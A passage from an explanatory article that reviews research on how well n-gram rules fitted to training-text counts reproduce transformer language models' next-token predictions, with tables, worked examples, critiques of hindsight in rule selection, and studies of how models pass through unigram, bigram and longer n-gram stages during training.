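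|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+++` | `the tired dog` | 1 | slept 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| `+*+` | `the * dog` | 4 | slept 1/2, barked 1/2 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| `+-+` | `the dog` | 0 | none | – | – |
| `+` | `dog` | 4 | slept 1/2, barked 1/2 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| `++-` | `the tired` | 1 | dog 1 | 1 | 0 |

The exact rule, `+++`, gives "slept" a probability of 1, so its distance from the model is ½(|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4. The wildcard rule, `+*+`, is off by 0.1 on each word, and its distance is 0.1. It is therefore a better fit than the exact rule. (In this tiny corpus, "dog" alone fits equally well because it matches the same four lines. In a larger one, it would also match "a dog" and "every dog".)

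Top-1 agreement ranks the two rules in the opposite order. The exact rule scores 1 because it and the model both put "slept" first. The wildcard rule scores 1/2 because it has a tie between "slept" and "barked". Nguyen selects the rule by distance before calculating top-1 agreement, so this context would count as 1/2 in the average even though the exact rule scores 1. The published percentages are therefore lower than they would be if Nguyen had selected rules by top-1 agreement.

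The method also never combines rules. A weighted average of the exact rule (weight 0.2) and the wildcard rule (weight 0.8) would give "slept" a probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as the model. A large distance from the best-fitting rule therefore shows that no single rule in the set reproduces the prediction, but a mixture of rules might.

### The models, the counts and the test text

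Nguyen trained new models for the experiments, so the training text was known exactly. The main model had 160 million parameters and made four passes through TinyStories, a collection of 480 million tokens that GPT-4 wrote from templated prompts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters made one pass through 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

Before training, Nguyen cut each corpus into sequences of 2,048 tokens and counted n-grams within these sequences. If a cut separated two neighbouring words, the model never processed them together, and the counts leave out that pair too. Nguyen took the counts from ordinary database tables of n-grams, which are practical for corpora of this size and suit wildcards better than a suffix array does. A suffix array groups copies of "the tired dog" together, but it scatters the matches for `the * dog` among everything that begins with "the".

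Nguyen kept the test text out of training. It consisted of 100 stories, totaling about 22,000 tokens, and ten sequences of 2,048 tokens each from Wikipedia articles. The models could use all the earlier text in a story or sequence that came from the same document, but the rules could use at most the last seven tokens.

### Agreement by context length

The table gives the average top-1 agreement, in percent, between each model and the rule with the smallest total variation distance. "Backoff" is a single rule that always uses the longest match up to the limit.

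| Corpus and rules | 1 token | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, full | 30.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| TinyStories, subgram | 30.0 | 44.5 | 53.1 | 60.0 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 71.1 |
| TinyStories, suffix | 30.0 | 44.4 | 52.2 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 65.6 |
| TinyStories, backoff | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Wikipedia, full | 24.3 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 54.4 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 |
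| Wikipedia, subgram | 24.3 | 39.0 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| Wikipedia, suffix | 24.3 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| Wikipedia, backoff | 24.3 | 36.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 43.9 |

With one token of context, all three rulesets contain the same two rules, so they score the same. With two tokens, their scores still hardly differ. The larger rulesets do better than the smaller ones as the context grows, because a longer context gives more ways to drop or replace tokens.

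At seven tokens, each kind of flexibility adds almost the same amount on both corpora. Choosing the length of the context, as the suffix ruleset allows, raises agreement by 8.9 percentage points over backoff on both TinyStories and Wikipedia. Dropping tokens adds another 5.5 on both, and wildcards add 6.9 on TinyStories and 6.7 on Wikipedia. Going from six tokens to seven raises the full ruleset's agreement by 4.0 points on TinyStories and 3.1 on Wikipedia, so longer rules would probably raise it further. But each added token multiplies the number of candidate rules by about 2.6, and some of the improvement may come from having more rules to choose from.

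Nguyen repeated the selection with L∞, the largest difference in probability on any single token. Agreement was slightly higher, and the paper's abstract gives these figures, rounded to 79% and 68%. The next table shows both versions for the full ruleset at seven tokens, along with how often the model's top choice was the actual next token.

| Test text | Agreement, rules selected by total variation | Agreement, rules selected by L∞ | Model's accuracy on the text |
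|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 78.0% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% | 67.7% | 54.9% |

L∞ may do better because the largest single difference is usually on one of the most likely tokens. Total variation also adds up small differences on thousands of unlikely tokens, so the rule that minimizes it can fit those tokens well but have a different top token.

On both corpora, the rules match the model's predictions more often than those predictions are correct, so the rules must match some of the model's errors. On Wikipedia, these shared errors account for at least 12.8 of the 67.7 percentage points of agreement.

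The full distributions match less well than the top tokens. Even with the best of 610 rules for each token, the average total variation distance was 0.274 on TinyStories and 0.388 on Wikipedia.

Agreement drops much less on Wikipedia than one would expect, given that Wikipedia is harder to predict than children's stories. Nguyen points to Wikipedia's larger training text as a counteracting factor, since it contains more n-grams and so provides more usable rules.

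### Why longer matches become overconfident

Nguyen calls the single-rule baseline "stupid backoff", after the method in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007). But Nguyen's baseline uses one context for all possible next tokens, so it is the longest-match model with a limit on match length. Its agreement at seven tokens is 57% on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia, not far from the very roughly 50% that Liu and colleagues found for unlimited matches on generated text.

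On Wikipedia, this baseline gains almost nothing from more than three tokens of context. A fourth token raises agreement by one point, and the next three leave it unchanged.

| Wikipedia | 1 token | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff, total variation | 0.768 | 0.656 | 0.609 | 0.597 | 0.598 | 0.599 | 0.600 |
| Backoff, L∞ | 0.480 | 0.394 | 0.359 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.398 | 0.405 |
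| Suffix, total variation | 0.768 | 0.638 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.497 | 0.488 | 0.483 |
| Suffix, L∞ | 0.480 | 0.375 | 0.303 | 0.265 | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.238 |

For backoff, the total variation distance is lowest at four tokens and then rises very slightly. The L∞ distance is lowest at three tokens, at 0.359, and then rises to 0.405.

The likely cause is that longer contexts have fewer matches, and a single match puts all the probability on one token. A longer match can improve the choice of top token but still overstate its probability. In the worked example, the only match for "the tired dog" gives the same top token as the model, but the distance is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the shorter context "dog".

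L∞ rises more than total variation because it is sensitive to overconfidence in a single token. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens. If a short context spreads its probability evenly over ten other tokens, the total variation distance is 1 and the L∞ distance is 0.1. If a longer context then puts all its probability on one of the model's ten tokens, total variation falls from 1 to 0.9, while L∞ rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

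The suffix ruleset contains the same long contexts, but it can use a shorter one wherever the longest is overconfident, so its distances keep falling. They could not have risen, because adding rules to a set can never increase the distance to the closest rule.

Another of Nguyen's tests suggests that models rely on shorter contexts when the exact one is rare. Each context in this test consisted of the marker that opens every story and the story's first token. The model has no earlier text at this point, so it and the rules work from the same information. TinyStories has only 691 different openings like this. For common openings, the counts for the exact opening were close to the model's prediction. For some rare openings, those counts were far from the prediction, but counts that used only the marker or only the first token were much closer.

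Backoff doesn't stall in the same way on TinyStories, where its agreement rises from 48.7% at three tokens to 56.7% at seven. The stories are formulaic, so even long contexts often have many matches. For example, the seven tokens "had never seen anything like it before" occur 4,529 times.

### Which rules fit best in a sample story

One of the stories that Nguyen kept out of training is about a rhinoceros named Roxy. The paper lists the best-fitting rule for each token in the story. After "Roxy loved to", the model and the best-fitting rule both give "play" as the most likely next token, although the story continues with "climb". The rule's pattern is `. * loved to`, which occurs 279,605 times. "Roxy" consists of two tokens, "R" and "oxy", but the pattern has a single wildcard in their place, so it matches any sentence in which a one-token subject, such as "She", loved to do something. Without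 the name, the counts reflect what characters in these stories usually love to do.

The best-fitting rule doesn't always have the same top token as the model. The story's next sentence begins with "She", and the model's top token after that is "would". The best-fitting rule uses a pattern containing "loved", "climb" and "She", which has 114 matches. The rule's top token is "climbed", which is also the next word in the story.

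The closest rule may also have very few matches. After "She had never seen anything like it before", the model and the closest rule both predict a full stop. With only the suffix ruleset, the best fit is the exact seven-token phrase, which has 4,529 matches. The full ruleset has a closer fit that drops "it", and "anything like before" occurs only twice in the training text. Presumably a full stop followed both times, so the rule gives it a probability of exactly 1. The model's own probability is probably so close to 1 that this rule fits better than one based on thousands of matches with a few exceptions. The method selects rules by distance alone, regardless of how many matches support them.

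On Wikipedia, wildcards help when the exact wording is rare. In a description of a bird whose front toes "are partially joined at the", the best-fitting pattern is `are * joined * the`. It has 470 matches, and its most likely continuation is "base", which is also the model's top prediction and the actual next word.

These patterns consist of particular tokens at fixed distances, with wildcards that accept any token. They therefore can't require just any animal's name, or a word that may appear anywhere earlier in the story. Nguyen suggests that rules based on categories of words might describe stronger models better, but leaves this to future work. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted more flexible rules from the attention layers of GPT-2 small, such as one that makes "English" more likely if "speaks"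 follows a Canadian city at any distance. But these rules describe parts of the network rather than its final predictions.

### Model size

Nguyen also trained models of three sizes on each corpus, each for one pass through the data. The table shows results for the full ruleset at seven tokens, with rules selected by total variation distance.

| Corpus and result | 160 million parameters | 420 million | 1.4 billion |
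|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, model's accuracy | 63.2% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| TinyStories, agreement with rules | 77.9% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| TinyStories, distance from rules | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Wikipedia, model's accuracy | 50.0% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia, agreement with rules | 63.8% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| Wikipedia, distance from rules | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.388 |

The larger models predict the text better, but the rules fit them about as well as they fit the smallest model. The fit is slightly worse by L∞ distance, which rises on average from 0.141 to 0.157 on TinyStories and from 0.135 to 0.150 on Wikipedia. Top-1 agreement changes by at most 0.4 points. The Wikipedia test covers only ten stretches of text, so changes this small may not be meaningful.

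The fit is stable across model sizes with a limit of seven tokens, but it gets worse in larger models with a limit of one. At that limit, the total variation distance rises with model size from 0.692 to 0.718 on TinyStories and from 0.737 to 0.768 on Wikipedia. Larger models' predictions are therefore less like simple word-pair statistics, probably because these models make better use of the rest of the context. Allowing rules with more tokens offsets the worse fit.

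This may explain why a test with a fixed context length seems to contradict Nguyen's result. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares Pythia models with a single 5-gram model, which uses at most four tokens of context, on sentences that people had also completed. The rank correlation between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Nguyen's rules, when limited to four tokens, also fit larger models slightly worse, with total variation distance rising from 0.398 to 0.417 on TinyStories and from 0.477 to 0.484 on Wikipedia. But the 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia rather than Pythia's training text, and the 5-gram test didn't select a different rule for each prediction, so the sizes of the declines aren't comparable.

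Izzo found that larger Pythia models generally matched the counts better for exact contexts from the training text, but the training loss pushes models towards those counts. The loss doesn't push models towards whichever of 610 patterns best fits a new sentence, so there is no similar reason to expect Nguyen's fit to improve with size. Nguyen's results also cover less than a ninefold range in model size and stop at 1.4 billion parameters, while the largest Pythia model has 12 billion.

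## Judging how much the fitted rules explain

Nguyen's full ruleset matches the model's top choice on 78% of the tokens in new children's stories, but Nguyen chose the rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. A large enough set of rules would contain a match for any prediction, even if the model had learned nothing from n-grams. The 78% therefore reflects both the n-gram counts and the freedom to choose among rules.

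### What hindsight adds

Suppose each rule has a 10% chance of sharing the model's top token by luck, independently of the other rules. Someone who can pick from eight rules after seeing the model's answer will then find a match 1 − 0.9^8 = 57% of the time, and with 44 rules, 99% of the time. Nguyen's rules are far from independent, since many match overlapping parts of the corpus, so luck should raise the match rate much less than this.

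Some of the chosen rules seem to fit by coincidence. One Wikipedia passage contains the words "because of its suggestive language Keith tells". The best-fitting rule at that point keeps "because", drops the next five tokens and replaces "tells" with a wildcard, so it predicts whatever tends to come two tokens after "because". That seems to have little bearing on what follows "Keith tells", and the rule's top token is "the", while the model's is "his".

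The table breaks the TinyStories result into steps, with a limit of seven tokens of context throughout.

| Freedom to choose | Candidate rules | Top-1 agreement | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the longest match) | 1 | 56.7% | 0.466 |
| Length of the match | 8 | 65.6% | 0.381 |
| Also which tokens to drop | 128 | 71.1% | 0.335 |
| Also where to put wildcards | 610 | 78.0% | 0.274 |

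Only the first row can be computed without knowing the model's output. The other three rows together add 21.3 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the same steps add 21.1 points, raising the figure from 43.9% to 65.0%, so they account for almost a third of the final figure.

Backoff agrees with the model on a substantial share of tokens, even though its rule isn't chosen to fit the model's prediction. With one token of context, it agrees with the TinyStories model on 30.0% of tokens, at an average distance of 0.738. With seven, agreement rises to 56.7% and the average distance falls to 0.466, so longer matches bring the counts closer to the model without the help of hindsight.

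The other 21 points also can't be dismissed as luck. Always taking the longest match is a crude policy that relies too heavily on phrases that occur once or twice. A better policy might pick many of the same rules as Nguyen without using the model's prediction. For this set of rules, the best such policy would have an average distance between 0.274 and 0.466, but nobody has established where in that range.

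### Could one-token rules do as well?

Nguyen anticipates the most extreme form of this objection, the useless ruleset described earlier, in which every token in the vocabulary has a rule that gives it a probability of 1. Nguyen replies that these one-token rules would generally have large distances, whereas the distances of the n-gram rules shrink as the rulesets grow.

The distance is easy to calculate. If a rule puts all its probability on token t, it differs from the model's prediction p by 1 − p(t) on that token. The differences on the other tokens also add up to 1 − p(t), because the rule gives them nothing. Half the total is

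d = ½ [(1 − p(t)) + (1 − p(t))] = 1 − p(t)

The one-token rule closest to the model's prediction is the one for the model's top token, and its distance from the prediction is one minus that token's probability. That distance is large when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

But in children's stories the model is often nearly certain, and then a one-token rule fits well. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its top choices are right as often as their probabilities imply, its average top probability equals its accuracy. That accuracy is 69.6% on TinyStories, so the rule's average distance from the model's predictions would be about 0.30. This estimate is not in Nguyen's paper, and the actual distance would be lower if the model were overconfident.

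By total variation, the full ruleset's 0.274 is only slightly better than one-token rules would probably achieve, and the suffix and subgram rulesets, at 0.381 and 0.335, are worse than that. Nguyen's rulesets compare much more favourably by L∞. For a one-token rule, L∞ is also one minus the top probability, since no other token's probability can exceed that remainder.

| Test text | Full ruleset, total variation | Full ruleset, L∞ | One-token rules, either measure (estimate) |
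|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.274 | 0.170 | 0.30 |
| Wikipedia | 0.388 | 0.150 | 0.45 |

The n-gram rules also achieve this with far less freedom, since there are only 610 of them, compared with about 33,000 one-token rules, and their probabilities come from the training text. So the reply shows that they do more than guess the top token, but not that they describe the model's predictions closely. An average distance of 0.274 is as large as the error of a rule that gives "floor" a probability of 1 when the model gives it 0.726.

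### Simple rules and complicated choices

Nguyen's second reply is to claim only a description, in the sense introduced earlier, and not an explanation. The paper separates the form of a prediction, which is how the prediction depends on the context once the rule is known, from selection, which is how that rule is chosen. It proposes that the form is often simple, even if selection is complex and remains unknown.

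That is a consistent position, and hindsight is no objection to a description. How informative the description is depends on how much of the work selection does. Neubig and Dyer (2016), in *Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-based and Neural Language Models*, wrote both n-gram and neural models as a weighted average of simpler predictions:

P(w | c) = Σ λ_k(c) P_k(w | c)

Here c is the context, each P_k is one of the simpler predictions, and the weights λ_k(c) add up to 1. In a classic interpolated n-gram model, the P_k are predictions from contexts of different lengths. If the P_k are instead the one-token rules and a neural network computes the weights, the weight on each token's rule is that token's probability, so the formula can reproduce any neural language model exactly. The rules are very simple, but choosing their weights takes the whole network. Simple rules are therefore evidence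 of a simple model only if choosing among them is also simple.

Later work has treated the result cautiously. Michaelov and colleagues mention that the 68–79% agreement depends on the method used to find the best rule for each token. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), which looks for the parts of a transformer that make bigram predictions, says that n-gram rulesets approximate transformers "to some degree".

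### Predictions that are stable across training runs

Nguyen's other main finding relies less on hindsight. It concerns model variance, the average distance between the predictions of different training runs. Nguyen tested five runs of the 160-million-parameter TinyStories model on about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training text, both common and rare. The models saw no text before the seven tokens. Nguyen chose a single rule for all five models from the eight in the suffix ruleset, taking the one with the smallest average distance from their predictions.

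Predictions for common contexts were generally closer to the exact counts, but frequency was a poor guide to individual cases. Among contexts that occurred only once, predictions ranged from almost matching the exact counts to having almost nothing in common with them. Model variance, or how much the five runs disagreed, was more informative. When it was low, at least one suffix rule tended to be close to all five runs' predictions, even if the context was rare and the exact counts were far from those predictions. Nguyen found nearly the same pattern for about 6,800 six-token contexts from Wikipedia.

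The poor fit at high variance is mathematically necessary, because no single prediction can be close to runs that are far from each other. This is true of any rule, including rules that have nothing to do with n-grams. The empirical finding is that stable predictions tended to be close to at least one of the eight rules, when they could have been far from all of them.

One possible reason is that stable predictions are often easy. Suppose all five runs give "time" a probability of at least 0.98 after "Once upon a". Then no two runs can be more than 0.02 apart, and a rule that gives "time" a probability of 1 is within 0.02 of every run. Both distances are small because the next word is easy to predict, however the models learned it.

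Fehlauer and colleagues provide some support for this reading. They compared five Pythia runs of each size on 4,662 tokens of the Pile's validation set. By the end of training, the runs agreed closely on tokens that the final model predicted with high confidence. Among tokens to which it gave a probability of one half or less, agreement hardly varied with predictability. A fair test of Nguyen's finding would therefore compare stable and unstable predictions that are equally uncertain, which Nguyen didn't do. If the stable ones were still closer to the rules, easy words could not fully explain the finding.

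Nguyen also suggests treating high-variance predictions as noise, which would exclude many of the words that carry a text's content. Fehlauer and colleagues found that training runs disagreed more about nouns, verbs and adjectives than about function words such as "the" and "of". Their runs differed in initial parameters as well as data order, so the variance in Nguyen's experiment may understate how much independently trained models differ.

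A prediction that is stable across training runs may also fail to match the counts for the exact context, as Izzo's comparison of runs showed. Nguyen's result is compatible with this because it also allows shorter contexts, but a stable prediction could be far from the counts for those too. For example, five models that had learned English grammar might all predict "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", even though the counts for "the cabinet" favoured "is".

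Low variance is thus a sign that some rule will probably fit, but it doesn't indicate which one. Measuring it also requires several trained models, so it can't replace a method that chooses the rule from the context. And because the models in this experiment were given only seven tokens of context, the result may not hold for predictions in the middle of a story, where the model can use all the preceding text.

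### Choosing a rule from the context alone

The most direct test would be to choose each rule without access to the model's prediction. A simple policy might take the longest match that occurs at least ten times. A more ambitious approach would be to train a small network to pick the best-fitting rule on some stories, then freeze it and score its choices on others. If the average distance were near 0.274, one could say in advance which rule fits, which is what Nguyen means by an explanation. If it stayed near 0.466, most of the improvement would depend on choosing the rule after seeing the model's prediction. No such test of Nguyen's rulesets appears to have been published by late 2026, so this design and the other tests of the rulesets described below are only proposals.

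The network would have to be weak, because a powerful one could do the language modelling itself and use the rules only to express its answer. Neubig and Dyer built a suitable network, though for a different purpose. It weighted n-gram predictions from contexts of different lengths. In the most restricted version, its only inputs were whether each context occurred in the corpus, how often it occurred and how many different words followed it.

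They tested this on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text with 890,000 words for training. Plain n-gram counts had a perplexity of 220.5 when a classic formula set the weights. The network reduced this to 144.4, or 142.6 when it also saw the previous word. Kneser–Ney smoothing reached 140.8 without a network and 135.2 with one. A neural language model scored 105.9. Much of the benefit of choosing the right context length could therefore be gained without hindsight, but n-grams of up to five words still predicted the text much less accurately than the neural model. These tests measured how well each model predicted real text, so they don't show how closely the weighted counts would match a neural model's predictions.

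Neubig and Dyer also encountered a problem that would affect any such test. If the network learns from the same text that supplies the counts, every long context has at least one match, itself, so the network learns to give long matches too much weight. They avoided this by dividing the text into ten parts and taking the counts for each part from the other nine.

Patterns with gaps can also be useful without hindsight. *Multinomial Loss on Held-out Data for the Sparse Non-negative Matrix Language Model* (2015) gives the example of predicting "dog" in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" from "brown" and "over the lazy", skipping the two words between them. In *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014), Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba combined many such patterns in one model that used only the context. The model matched the best recurrent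 networks of the time on a benchmark of a billion words. This makes it more plausible that some of the gain from Nguyen's dropped tokens and wildcards would remain without hindsight, though a transformer is a stronger model to match than those networks.

*What's in a Tree?* (2026) introduces "tree-grams", hierarchical n-gram models that also predict from the context alone, and compares them with transformers of the same size, context length and number of training steps. The tree-grams had a lower loss with short contexts, and the deeper transformers had a lower loss with longer ones. But tree-grams are trained models rather than tables of counts, and equal losses wouldn't imply equal predictions.

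### Testing the rules on another run

A second test would be to choose the best-fitting rule for one training run and measure its distance from another run's prediction. If the fit is much worse, the rule probably matched something peculiar to the first run. Nguyen used all five models both to choose each rule and to score it, but one could instead choose it using four and score it on the fifth.

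This test would detect rules that fit noise, but it wouldn't remove hindsight. A rule's distance from the second run can exceed its distance from the first by at most the distance between the runs. If the two runs make nearly the same prediction, a rule that matches the first by coincidence will also match the second. Passing the test would therefore mean little when predictions are stable.

### Using the wrong counts

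One could measure luck directly by taking all 610 predictions from a random other position in the same story and choosing the one closest to the model's prediction. There would be just as many candidates, and they would be about as confident, but they would have no connection to the context. Shuffling all the tokens in the corpus would be too easy a test to pass, because almost every long pattern would disappear and leave few rules to choose from. Suppose the predictions chosen from other positions agreed with the model on 40% of tokens. Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance described earlier, would then turn the observed 78% into (0.78 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.63.

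One could also test whether the fit depends on the model's own training text. This would involve training a model on half of TinyStories and fitting the rules twice, once with counts from that half and once with counts from the half the model never saw. The two fits might well be almost equal. Michaelov and colleagues got almost the same result when they swapped corpora, although they used shorter sequences and didn't choose a rule for each token. Equal fits would mean that the rules capture what children's stories have in common, and that the particular training text hardly matters.

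None of these tests can show that the counts cause the predictions. That requires changing the training text and training the model again. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) does this for rules of grammar, such as matching a pronoun to a person's gender, by adding or removing text that supports a rule in both TinyStories and a web corpus and comparing several training runs. The same approach could test a pattern such as `. * loved to` by removing half the sentences in which it precedes "play". If the model's probability for "play" then fell as much as the new counts implied, that would be evidence that the model had learned the statistic. This test would not involve choosing a rule after seeing the model's predictions.

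## Following agreement through training

A language model's predictions are random at the start of training, and n-gram counts only partly reproduce them by the end. Developers often save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers compare its predictions with n-gram statistics at different points. In these comparisons, the predictions first move towards plain word frequencies, then towards the statistics of word pairs, and then towards those of longer sequences. They later move away from the simpler statistics.

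### Comparing a series of checkpoints

The researcher chooses test text that the model doesn't train on, computes the n-gram predictions for it once, and compares each checkpoint's predictions with them. The n-gram counts usually come from the whole training corpus, even for early checkpoints that have processed little of it. Nguyen argues that this makes almost no difference for common n-grams, whose relative frequencies are similar in any large sample. It could matter for a rare phrase, because a checkpoint can't have learned from text that comes later in training.

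The predictions change fastest at the beginning of training, so the checkpoints should be closest together there. Pythia has checkpoints after 1, 2, 4 and 8 training steps (one batch of text each), doubling up to 512, and then more widely spaced ones from step 1,000 to the last step, 143,000. Checkpoints only every 10,000 steps would miss the word-frequency stage entirely.

### From single words to longer sequences

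Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared how models and children learn words. They trained an LSTM and a small transformer to predict the next token, and two other networks, one a version of BERT, to fill in missing tokens using the words on both sides. At about 200 points in training, they measured the KL divergence between predictions from n-gram counts and each model's predictions, with the count-based distribution as the first argument so that the result stayed finite.

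All four models first approached the unigram distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency in the corpus, whatever the context. This made some predictions worse. An untrained model gives each of roughly 30,000 tokens about the same probability. "Lollipop" is rarer than one token in 30,000, so a model that has learned only token frequencies gives it a lower probability than an untrained model does, even when it is the correct next token. The average loss still falls because common tokens make up most of the text.

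As the models approached the unigram distribution, they also got closer to the bigram distribution, but this didn't mean they were using the previous word. For the two next-token models, the bigram and unigram distributions differed by 3.86 bits on average, so a model that knew only word frequencies would already be that close to the bigram predictions. The better evidence for a bigram stage is that the divergence from the bigram distribution kept falling after the models started to move away from the unigram distribution. It then reached a minimum and rose.

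Any good predictor's predictions will resemble word frequencies to some extent, since common words are more likely. But this alone wouldn't make the resemblance peak and then decline. Chang and Bergen conclude that the models temporarily relied too much on word frequencies, and then on word pairs.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a 124-million-parameter transformer five times and saved 222 checkpoints from each run. The correlation with unigram log-probabilities peaked at around step 1,000, and the correlations with bigrams, trigrams, 4-grams and 5-grams peaked later, in that order. The table shows how checkpoints from different stages continued the words "This is".

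| Step | Training tokens so far | Continuation of "This is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "469 gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta Sale Berlin…" |
| 100 | 3.3 million | a long row of commas |
| 1,000 | 33 million | "a few of the first of the same of the world's…" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | "a great way to make a difference in your life." |
| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | "a great opportunity to own a beautiful home…" |

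At step 100, "the", commas and full stops made up 99.8% of the output. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the continuations contained "of the first". The low sampling temperature of 0.3 exaggerates this repetition, because when the model gives one token twice the probability of another, that token is sampled ten times as often.

The five runs were most alike almost exactly when they were closest to the unigram distribution. They then grew less alike until they neared the 5-gram stage, and more alike again for the rest of training. The runs all have the same word frequencies to learn, but they can apparently go beyond word pairs in somewhat different ways. The differences were small, however, with correlations between runs above 0.95 from step 1,000 onwards. Individual tokens also had similar learning curves across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run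 than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were.

### Testing models on text from n-gram models

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the procedure in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They generated text from n-gram models of the Pile and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on it. This text has the short-range statistics of the corpus but is otherwise as random as possible.

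A bigram model of the four-line corpus from the first section could generate "the dog slept on the dog sat on the cat". Every pair of neighbouring words occurs in the corpus, but the text makes no sense. A language model that uses only the previous word will predict such text as well as any predictor can. A model that has learned what dogs sleep on will assign high probability to "floor" or "sofa" after "slept on the", so its loss will be higher when the text continues with "dog".

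As with exact contexts, the average loss on this text is the n-gram model's entropy plus the language model's KL divergence from the n-gram model. The entropy is 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text, and any loss above that is divergence. Unlike Chang and Bergen's, this divergence is measured on contexts that the n-gram model generated, and the early part of such a context is usually nonsense.

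Pythia's loss on the unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on the unigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, as one would expect if the models had begun to use longer contexts. Different random seeds gave nearly the same curves. Belrose and colleagues retrained the models with 14 and 70 million parameters using a much longer warm-up, the initial period in which the size of the training steps gradually increases. This didn't consistently change the shape of the curves.

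After about step 1,000, the loss fell again, but the models probably had not returned to the bigram statistics they learned earlier. For the largest model at late checkpoints, the loss fell over the course of a generated text, which suggests that the model was inferring the statistics from the text itself. In some smaller models, the loss rose again late in training.

The loss on text from trigram and 4-gram models never rose. The trigram curve flattened at about the point where the unigram and bigram curves were rising. Predictions can therefore move away from the statistics of word pairs while still getting closer to those of longer sequences.

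### Distances from the fitted rules

Nguyen followed the best-fitting rules through training in the same way, using the 160-million-parameter TinyStories model. For rules limited to four or fewer tokens of context, the total variation distance fell at first and eventually rose. For rules with six or seven tokens of context, it was still falling when training ended.

The best-fitting rules also became better at predicting the actual next token throughout training, as long as they could use more than one token of context. They kept improving even after the distance between their predictions and the model's had stopped falling. Nguyen takes this to mean that the choice among rules improves with training. But Nguyen fits the rules to the model's predictions, so they should improve whenever the model does, whether or not the model works by choosing among such rules.

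### A regression on three simple predictors

Michaelov and colleagues ran the widest comparison, covering 1,418 model instances, each a single checkpoint from one training run. They used Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, two sizes of an open copy of GPT-2, and 18 new models they trained themselves. Six of the new models were transformers, six used Mamba, which carries forward a compressed state instead of using attention, and six used RWKV, a modern recurrent network. Models with the same seed processed the same text in the same order, whatever their architecture.

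The test words came from web sentences that don't occur in either training corpus. Michaelov and colleagues picked one word from each sentence, the fifth or later, and gave the models the part of the sentence before it. They kept only words that were a single token for every model, and only sentences with no capital letter after the first word. The test therefore contains almost no names and few rare words, for which n-grams may be a poorer guide. This selection and the short context, at most a sentence, probably both favour the n-gram counts.

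In all three architectures, the correlation between the models' log-probabilities and n-gram log-probabilities peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, and they fell furthest in the largest models.

Words that are common overall also tend to have high 5-gram probabilities, so separate correlations can't show which of the two the model's predictions follow. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

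log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ log P₁(word) + b₅ log P₅(word) + c × similarity

P is the model's probability for the word, P₁ is the word's overall frequency, and P₅ is its 5-gram probability, computed with stupid backoff. The similarity compares the word's vector with an average of the vectors for the words before it. "Dog" would score higher after a sentence about cats than after one about taxes. The regression fits a, b₁, b₅ and c to the model's log-probabilities for about 78,000 words.

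The weight on word frequency rose sharply at first, while the weight on 5-grams dipped slightly below zero. The frequency weight then fell and the 5-gram weight rose until both levelled off. Similarity to the context had some weight from early on and kept it throughout training. Larger models ended with less weight on frequency and more on 5-grams than smaller ones. The weight on frequency never fell to zero, so the trained models still give common words more probability than would be expected from the 5-gram counts and similarity.

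*The Direction of Ignorance*, a 2026 paper, found a sign of the same preference inside the network. It tested how well a single direction in the model's internal vectors could encode the frequencies of all tokens. In untrained Pythia models, the encoded frequencies were about as far from the true ones as a uniform distribution is. Within a few thousand training steps, they matched almost exactly. Fully trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models also have such a direction.

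The exact timing of the stages varied. Larger Pythia models went through them earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 models went through them earlier than the larger. The stages also didn't occur after a fixed amount of text. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step and the other models about half a million, yet the others generally reached each stage in fewer steps.

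### What 98% of the variance means

The 98% of variance mentioned earlier comes from early in training, when R² peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model. The weight on word frequency was also greatest at that point. The models were predicting little more than word frequencies, and word frequency was one of the predictors, so a nearly perfect fit is unsurprising.

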